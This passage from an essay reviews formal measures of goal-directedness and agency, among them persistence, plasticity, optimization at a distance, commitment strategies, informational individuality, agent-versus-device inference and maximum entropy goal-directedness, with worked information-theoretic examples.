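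Lee and McShea measure persistence with their score for moves towards a goal. They measure plasticity by how much longer an animal's path becomes when it starts farther away. If each extra metre of distance adds two metres of path, its plasticity is ½, and if the animal always goes straight to the goal, it is 1. They argue that one person can be more persistent than another but less plastic. For example, someone who zigzags constantly towards a goal, making many moves in nearly the right direction but little headway, is more persistent but less plastic than someone who mostly drifts about and now and then heads straight for the goal.

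Both qualities involve losing information. In a 1956 passage reproduced in Inquiry Into Inquiry's *Regulation In Biological Systems* (2019), W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, argues that an essential function of a regulator is to stop variety in disturbances from reaching the quantity it controls. The next extract, in Inquiry Into Inquiry's *Cybernetics • Regulation In Biological Systems • Selection 7* (2019), describes a buyer who tests two heated water-baths for a day. The better bath is the one whose temperature record gives no information about the heat and cold that reached it. Samengo similarly treats forgetting starting states as a mark of goals.

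So a good regulator leaves little information about disturbances in the outcome, while persistent information about a goal requires the outcome to retain information about the target. We can calculate both amounts for a water-bath. Suppose uncorrected disturbances would shift its temperature with a standard deviation of 2 °C, the regulator removes 90% of each shift, and the thermometer's error has a standard deviation of 0.2 °C. In one case, someone also resets the dial between runs, with a standard deviation of 1 °C. If all these quantities are Gaussian, a temperature reading carries the following information.

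| Water-bath | Information about the disturbance (bits) | Information about the dial setting (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| No regulator | 3.33 | 0 |
| Regulator, dial never changes | 0.50 | 0 |
| Regulator, dial changes between runs | 0.03 | 1.88 |

The regulator works equally well in the last two rows, but the dial leaves information about its setting only if it changes. A marble in a bowl resembles the middle row, since it is persistent and plastic but has only one resting place. The gravestone, by contrast, has 10 bits of lasting information but no tendency to correct anything.

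Lee and McShea's measures require an experimenter to name the goal in advance, because progress can't be identified without it, and they assume that the goal doesn't change. Comparing distant windows of behaviour doesn't require guessing the goal, but it can't distinguish a goal from another lasting trait, such as a limp. An experimenter could therefore compare windows to find out what lasts, guess which outcome it favours, and then push the animal off course to see whether it returns.

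Persistence and plasticity have a well-known weakness, which is that marbles and pendulums have them too. Nagel tried to exclude such systems by requiring independence among the variables that govern them. Bedau works through several readings of this condition and finds a counterexample to each:

- If the condition is that at least two independent variables affect the system, a pendulum on a rubber band satisfies it, because temperature changes the length of the band.
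- If at least two independent forces must restore the system to its goal, a steel bob hanging above a magnet qualifies, since gravity and magnetism both pull it back.
- If the restoring forces must be independent of the disturbances, the condition excludes most real goal-directed systems, because they work by matching one to the other.
- Nagel's later version allows such a match if it comes from the way the system is built and not just from laws of nature. But the marble returns because of the way the bowl is built, and stops returning when someone smashes it.

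Requiring lasting information about a target would exclude the ordinary marble and pendulum, but not a slightly different magnetic pendulum. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the magnet goes to the left or the right of a steel bob, and the magnet is strong enough to hold the bob on that side. The resting position then carries 1 bit for as long as the magnet stays there. The bob also returns after a push and reaches the same place from either side. Persistent information, persistence and plasticity together therefore do not exclude a steel bob.

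Philosophers disagree about what else a goal needs. Bedau proposes that the behaviour must be of value to something. If an animal used a marble in a bowl as an organ of balance, the marble would become part of a goal-directed system without moving any differently. Value may well be part of the answer, but nobody could detect it by tracking the marble's movement. Babcock and McShea accept that even a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, and reserve agency for systems that guide themselves from within. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measure reflects how well a formal model fits the system. Bedau had already rejected the related idea that a system has a goal only relative to people's interest in it, since undiscovered organisms presumably have goals too.

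An observer can at least measure how much a system varies its methods when something blocks the usual ones. If someone places a board between the steel bob and the magnet, the bob comes to rest against the board, whereas the guinea pig goes around an obstacle. A bacterium is somewhere in between. It can't plan a detour, but it keeps setting off in random new directions, and one of them may take it past the obstacle.

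## Which definitions of agency rest on dependence over time?

The steel bob and its magnet pass every test based only on lasting information and recovery from disturbance, so a definition of agency must require something more. Some formal proposals require an action to affect a distant outcome, others require a goal or a system to last from one moment to the next, and under one, a single decision can count as fully goal-directed.

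### Optimizing things far away

Wentworth's idea of optimization at a distance is partly a response to the problem that a common model of agents can also count a rock as one. The model draws a boundary in a causal diagram. Arrows into the boundary are the agent's observations, arrows out of it are its actions, and the actions optimize something. But anyone can draw such a boundary around a rock and define its goal as doing exactly what it does, which would make the rock a perfect agent.

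Wentworth's solution is to count only systems that optimize things far away from themselves, where "far" means that many layers of causes lie in between. The planner's phone calls in March are far from the party in June. A rock in the corner of a room doesn't qualify, because it leaves the rest of the room almost unchanged.

Distance also helps with two other problems. First, air molecules constantly strike the planner's skin, but by the Telephone Theorem, only information that survives all the layers in between can affect what happens in June, so the collisions needn't count as observations or actions. Second, the exact position of the boundary matters less. Drivers sometimes feel that the car is part of their body, and moving the boundary from the driver's skin to the car's bumper doesn't change what information reaches a distant outcome.

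Wentworth at first doubted the idea because of dynamic programming, a method that works backwards from later outcomes to the value of earlier choices. If u(X) is the utility of a distant outcome X, each action A has an expected utility

u′(A) = E[u(X) | do(A)]

where do(A) means that the agent takes action A. An agent that maximises u over parties in June therefore also maximises u′ over phone calls in March, so distance seems to make no difference.

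But this translation works in only one direction. Every goal about June has an equivalent goal about March, but many goals about March have no equivalent about June. For example, someone may want to hold the phone in their left hand. No preference about the party would produce that behaviour, because the party is the same whichever hand they use. Optimizing something close in time is trivial, since even the rock does it, but optimizing something distant may not be.

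This answers the objection, but Wentworth acknowledged that it does not prove that some systems optimize at a distance and others don't. One reader also argued that it is much harder to recognise an agent that pursues its goal incompetently than to tell a rock from a person, especially if the observer knows little about how the agent works.

### Why optimization cannot grow with distance

Wentworth then proved a limit on how much an optimizer can achieve at a distance. If a marble could be in any of 16 slots, and someone tilts and shakes the box so that it ends up in one of four, they have applied 2 bits of optimization. More generally, the number of bits applied to a layer M is the relative entropy

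D(M) = Σ P_opt(m) log₂ [P_opt(m) / P_ref(m)]

where P_opt gives the probabilities with the optimizer at work, and P_ref gives them for some reference case, such as random actions. One can split the bits for two successive layers in two ways:

D(Mᵢ) + D(Mᵢ₊₁ | Mᵢ) = D(Mᵢ₊₁) + D(Mᵢ | Mᵢ₊₁)

The second term on the left is zero, because the world responds to any given state of layer i in the same way in both cases. The last term can't be negative. So D(Mᵢ₊₁) is at most D(Mᵢ), and the bits of optimization never increase from one layer to the next. The first layer has to include everything the optimizer does, so for the planner it contains all the actions from March to June.

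One reader illustrated the limit with an online game that accepts 10,000 yes-or-no inputs per second. In an hour, a player can supply 36 million bits, so they can't guarantee any event that would have a probability below 2^(−36,000,000) with random inputs. Another reader pointed out that the limit depends on the reference behaviour. If the reference is a player who never touches the keyboard, any key press has a reference probability of zero, so the number of bits is infinite and the limit excludes nothing.

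A few bits can also have an enormous effect, since a few lines of code might be enough to start a superintelligence that transforms the world. Wentworth replied that the sender could not choose a specific target for the superintelligence without supplying more bits. The measure therefore reflects how precisely someone can choose an outcome, but it is a poor guide to how much they can change.

Wentworth's proof doesn't mention information about goals, but a suitable reference connects the two. Let the reference be the average behaviour of all the agents in a goal ensemble. The bits of optimization, averaged over the goals, are then equal to the mutual information between the goal and the outcome:

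Σ p(g) D(P(M | g) ‖ P(M)) = I(G; M)

With this reference, the limit is the data-processing inequality for information about the goal. This limit is zero bits for a two-site agent that always prefers A, because its goal never varies. But if the reference is an agent that picks sites by tossing a coin, the same agent applies 0.53 bits of optimization to its position. Optimization at a distance can therefore detect a fixed goal if we can specify what would have happened without it.

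This definition requires an agent's influence to last, but it doesn't require anything to last inside the agent. Someone who seals a letter for their grandchildren to open in fifty years affects a distant event with one action, and can forget the letter the next day. Their later behaviour may then share no information with the letter.

### Goals that an agent won't drop

In contrast, Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, require persistence in the agent itself. Their theory uses a formal logic of belief, choice and time. An agent has a persistent goal p if it meets two conditions:

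- It wants p to become true later, and believes that p is not true now.
- It will not drop this goal before it believes either that p has come true or that p never will.

If the planner has a persistent goal of holding the party, losing the caterer doesn't end the goal, because a party is still possible. But the planner would also have to keep the goal if the friend whose birthday the party celebrates moved abroad. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call such commitment fanatical. Cohen and Levesque also allow a relativized commitment, which the agent can drop when its reason for the goal no longer holds.

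Rao and Georgeff propose several commitment strategies. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also drops the intention if it believes success is impossible, and an open-minded one drops it if it no longer has the goal that the intention served.

These definitions specify when a goal may end but set no minimum duration. A goalkeeper's aim of stopping a shot can be a persistent goal even though it lasts only a second. Someone who has wanted to write a novel for thirty years but would drop the idea on a whim does not have a persistent goal.

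A decay curve can't show this difference. Suppose one planner abandons plans for a party only on learning that it is impossible, and another does so whenever it loses interest. If each has a 5% chance of giving up in any week, information about their goals fades at the same rate. To tell them apart, an observer would need to know what each planner believed when it gave up.

The logic also leaves open how committed an agent should be. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, studied this in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores points by reaching holes that appear and disappear at random. Bold agents finished their current plan before reconsidering, while cautious agents reconsidered at every opportunity. The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones spent time reconsidering plans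 that were still good, but did worse when it changed quickly, because they kept heading for holes that no longer existed.

A simple calculation shows why the best level of commitment depends on the world. Suppose reconsidering takes 2 steps, and the agent's target vanishes with a small probability γ at each step. If the agent reconsiders every k steps, it spends about 2/k of its time thinking and about γk/2 of it pursuing targets that have gone. The total is smallest when

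k = 2/√γ

If the world's rate of change, γ, rises a hundredfold from 0.0001 to 0.01, the agent should reconsider its plans ten times as often, every 20 steps instead of every 200. How long an agent's plans last therefore depends on its surroundings as well as its character, and a decay curve from one setting may not apply to another.

### Individuals that carry their past forward

All these accounts assume that we already know which system is the agent. Biehl (2018) argues in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* that an observer has to identify the same entity over time before treating its actions as one sequence, and that such sequences seem necessary for revealing a goal.

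In *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues propose that individuals are the parts of the world that carry information from their own past into their own future. They hope that visitors to another planet could use this principle to find living things without knowing in advance what they look like.

To apply it, an observer divides the world into a system S and an environment E. The system's autonomy is the information its present state provides about its next one:

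A* = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ)

A second quantity, I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ), measures how much information the environment adds about the system's next state when the system's current state is already known. To find an individual's boundary, the observer adds variables to the system one by one and keeps those that increase its autonomy. Adding an animal's metabolism to a description of its movements should make its future more predictable, whereas adding another animal's legs should not.

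Autonomy never falls as a system grows, so no system has more of it than the whole world. It is also high for inert things, such as the gravestone with its 10 bits. Autonomy doesn't measure the ability to correct errors, which Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge individuals also need. They regard this self-preservation as a useful way to distinguish biological from merely physical things.

They have another version of autonomy, which counts only what the environment doesn't already reveal:

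A = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ)

This helps with the robot that steers towards a lamp in one of eight places. Once the robot is beside the lamp, its current position gives 3 bits of information about its next position, so A* is 3 bits. But the lamp's position gives the same information, so A is zero. For a robot that picks one of the eight places at random and stays there, A* and A are both 3 bits. However, A would also be zero for a robot that had memorised the lamp's position and no longer needed to see it. As with the instruction follower and the bystander, the records are not enough to tell this robot from one that still steers by the lamp, so someone has to move the lamp.

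Biehl looks for entities in particular histories. An entity is a pattern spread over space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. For example, the two-site agent is at A at two distant moments with probability 0.41, compared with 0.25 if the two positions were independent. The pattern's log-probability is therefore log₂ (0.41/0.25) = 0.71 bits higher than under independence. Averaging this quantity over all four pairs of positions gives 0.32 bits, the height of the plateau. For patterns with more parts, Biehl considers every way of dividing the pattern and takes the lowest value. Soap bubbles also qualify as entities. Biehl leaves defining goals to later work.

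Measures of shared information also cannot show which of two identical objects is the later stage of a given object, because each completely describes the other. Doubrovinski (2026) solves this in *Individuality from information and intervention* by changing one of the two, since the change affects that object's future but need not affect the copy's.

Doubrovinski works with cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to a fixed rule. A lineage is a sequence of regions in which each region nearly determines the next, and changes to earlier regions carry over into later ones. The second condition excludes patterns such as a patch of empty cells drifting across an empty grid. The patch meets the first condition because it is perfectly predictable from step to step, but a change to the original patch does not travel with it.

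### Agent or device?

Unlike the measures of individuality, the method in *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) refers to goals. It compares two explanations of the same trajectory, one in which the system is a device that responds to its inputs according to a rule, and one in which it is an agent that chooses actions to serve a goal. Starting from even odds, it uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each explanation given the trajectory.

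In the test, a triangle moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons. The device model predicted each move from the triangle's last move and the contents of the cell in front of it. In the agent model, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were nearly 300 million to 1 in favour of a device. When it went straight to a balloon, they were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because a simple rule would have been unlikely to get it there at all.

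When a system's goal changes, the assumption about how long goals persist can affect whether the system is classed as an agent. In one trajectory, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another before reaching the first. An agent model with a fixed goal fitted this path so poorly that the device model was about a trillion times more probable. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), the agent model became about 700 trillion times more probable than the device model.

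The second model still favours lasting goals, because each change of goal lowers the probability it gives to the trajectory. With four goals, a change at step 30 lowers the log probability by about 7 bits. A perfectly rational move adds at most 2 bits over a random guess among four directions, so a new goal has to guide at least four moves to make up for the change. If the triangle changed goals after every move, the agent model would explain its path no better than chance.

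The test doesn't require the agent to remember its goal. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network reacts to each position without searching ahead, but "it wants to win" is a much shorter description of it than a list of its weights. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule it follows and the goal it serves are about equally easy to describe.

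The comparison depends on which devices and goals the observer includes. An observer with only two explanations available gave a triangle that moved at random for 100 steps a 92% probability of being a device, although neither explanation predicted its movement well. If the set of devices includes every computable process, weighted by the length of the program that describes it, then it also includes a program that works out the best action for any goal and takes it. The length of that program sets a fixed limit on the advantage of calling something an agent, however long the trajectory. Orseau and colleagues suggest reducing this effect by also penalising programs that take a long time to run.

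### Goal-directedness in a single decision

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also ask how well a goal predicts behaviour, but they compare the prediction with chance instead of with a device. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For each level of success at a goal, they take the most random policy that achieves it. They then find which of these policies best predicts the real behaviour:

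MEG = max over π of the average of Σ [log₂ π(D | inputs) + log₂ k]

Here π(D | inputs) is the probability that the policy gives to the decision D, and k is the number of options. The sum covers all the decisions. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their figures are smaller by a factor of 0.69.)

The main example for MEG is a mouse that smells cheese on its left or right and makes one move. If it always goes towards the cheese, MEG is 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, MEG is 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, just as mutual information is the same for reliable success and reliable failure.

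MEG doesn't require persistence, because one move is enough for the highest possible score. The table compares MEG with Krakauer and colleagues' autonomy A* for several simple systems, where each system's state includes its goal.

| System | Autonomy (bits) | MEG per decision (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Gravestone with one of 1,000 names | 10 | 0 |
| Two-site agent with a lasting goal, A or B | 1.11 | 0.53 |
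| Two-site agent that always prefers A | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Agent that gets a new random goal at every step and goes to the right site 90% of the time | 0 | 0.53 |

The gravestone scores zero on MEG because it has no options. The three agents have equal scores because each goes to its currently preferred site 90% of the time, and MEG does not depend on how long the preference lasts.

Time does affect MEG through the choice of which goals to consider. Suppose an agent prefers A for 50 steps and then B for 50 steps. If every utility function considered gives each site a fixed value, none predicts the agent's behaviour better than chance, and MEG is zero. If the values may change halfway through, MEG is again 0.53 bits per decision. Researchers can therefore choose to require persistence by excluding goals that change, but MEG itself does not require it.

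MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent's decisions can affect a later variable T only through an intermediate variable S, the agent is at most as goal-directed towards T as it is towards S. In their words, an agent directed at next week "must also be goal-directed with respect to tomorrow". This resembles Wentworth's limit on bits of optimization and has a similar consequence at short distances, where every deterministic policy has the maximum score with respect to its own actions if the possible utility functions are varied enough. If the rock had any options, its supposed goal of doing what it does would easily pass this test. They therefore recommend measuring goal-directedness towards variables other than the actions themselves. For example, scoring a language model by its own output would reveal little.

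Their experiments show that an easy goal provides weak evidence of goal-directedness. In a small grid with a cliff, they widened the target from one square to four and calculated the best policy each time. The goal-directedness score for the target fell as it widened, because more policies could do well. When they instead used a neural network to search for the utility function that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest target squares, and a narrower goal predicted this better than the full target did.

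### Does agency depend on the observer?

Each of these measures requires choices that the system itself doesn't settle. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They start from an existing definition, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. Whether a system meets each condition, they argue, depends on a prior choice:

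- The physicist Niels Bohr observed that someone's stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what they are doing with it.
- Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables someone includes in the causal model.
- A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C fits the goal of setting it to 20 °C, so an observer needs some principle to decide which goals are meaningful.
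- A machine that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if changes in its output count, and isn't if only changes in its rule count.

Abel and colleagues call these choices, taken together, a reference frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of frames and a proof to later work. They describe the choices as arbitrary, but also suggest that observers might select frames by how well the frames predict or explain behaviour. The choice is less arbitrary if some frames predict behaviour much better than others.

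Rajcic and Søgaard deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, and argue that goals have no definite level of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They add that agents respond to each other. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's, and calculating what either would do soon becomes impractical. These are real obstacles, but the first concerns which goal a mouse has more than whether it has one, and the second shows that a quantity may be hard to calculate, not that it doesn't exist.

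Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained further classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as evidence that a network's weights don't directly encode its goal, because many different weights can serve the same goal. But a classifier can miss information that the weights contain. Running a network on examples from both tasks would presumably show which one it had learned, so the weights must contain that information in some form.

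### Replies in favour of an objective measure

A quantity can depend on a frame of reference without being a matter of opinion. A train passenger's speed is zero relative to the seat and 100 km/h relative to the track, and everyone can agree on both figures. Similarly, once observers have specified the goal ensemble, the time windows and the level of detail, the information shared between the windows has a definite value. Observers may still disagree about which ensemble matters.

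Some results also hold in many frames. Renaming the states leaves mutual information unchanged and adding detail can't reduce it, so if a camera also recorded the two-site agent's posture, the mutual information at long lags in the same ensemble would still be at least 0.32 bits. Evidence of persistence therefore holds under every finer description, although a coarser one may hide it. Doubrovinski similarly proves that lineages in cellular automata don't depend on how an observer labels the cells or measures distance between them. The lineages do depend on what counts as a separate cell that someone could change.

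Interventions can rule out some goals that fit past behaviour by coincidence. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that real goals may keep predicting behaviour when conditions change, while spurious ones fail. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, proposes intervention-based tests to distinguish systems that merely appear to have goals from mechanisms that "genuinely store and stabilise goal information". Among the formal proposals, this is closest to the idea that goals are persistent information, and it adds the useful requirement that a mechanism stabilise the information as well as store it. For example, a planner who compares three calendars and corrects the one that differs is stabilising the stored information, which a gravestone does not do for the name carved on it.

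However, stabilisation makes the test harder to carry out, because the experimenter has to change several of the calendars at once to move the party. Stabilisation also isn't enough to make something a goal, since relay stations can protect a message from errors without pursuing anything the message describes.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue in *A Matter of Time* that persistence and a return to a preferred state are too permissive as a definition of agency, because flames, hurricanes and thermostats show them too. They think a definition must also consider where a system's norms come from. A living cell differs from these systems because it produces the parts that keep it going, and it has to keep replacing them as they wear out at different rates. Its standard of success therefore comes from what it needs to continue, not from what an observer or a designer prefers.

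This proposal requires more dependence over time than any of the others. López-Díaz and Gershenson reserve "goal-directedness" for activity that tends to keep such a system viable. An agent must also anticipate possible futures by adjusting how it interacts with its surroundings. A bacterium might meet these conditions, but a delivery robot probably wouldn't, however persistently it headed for its destination, because people choose the destination, charge the battery and replace the worn-out wheels.
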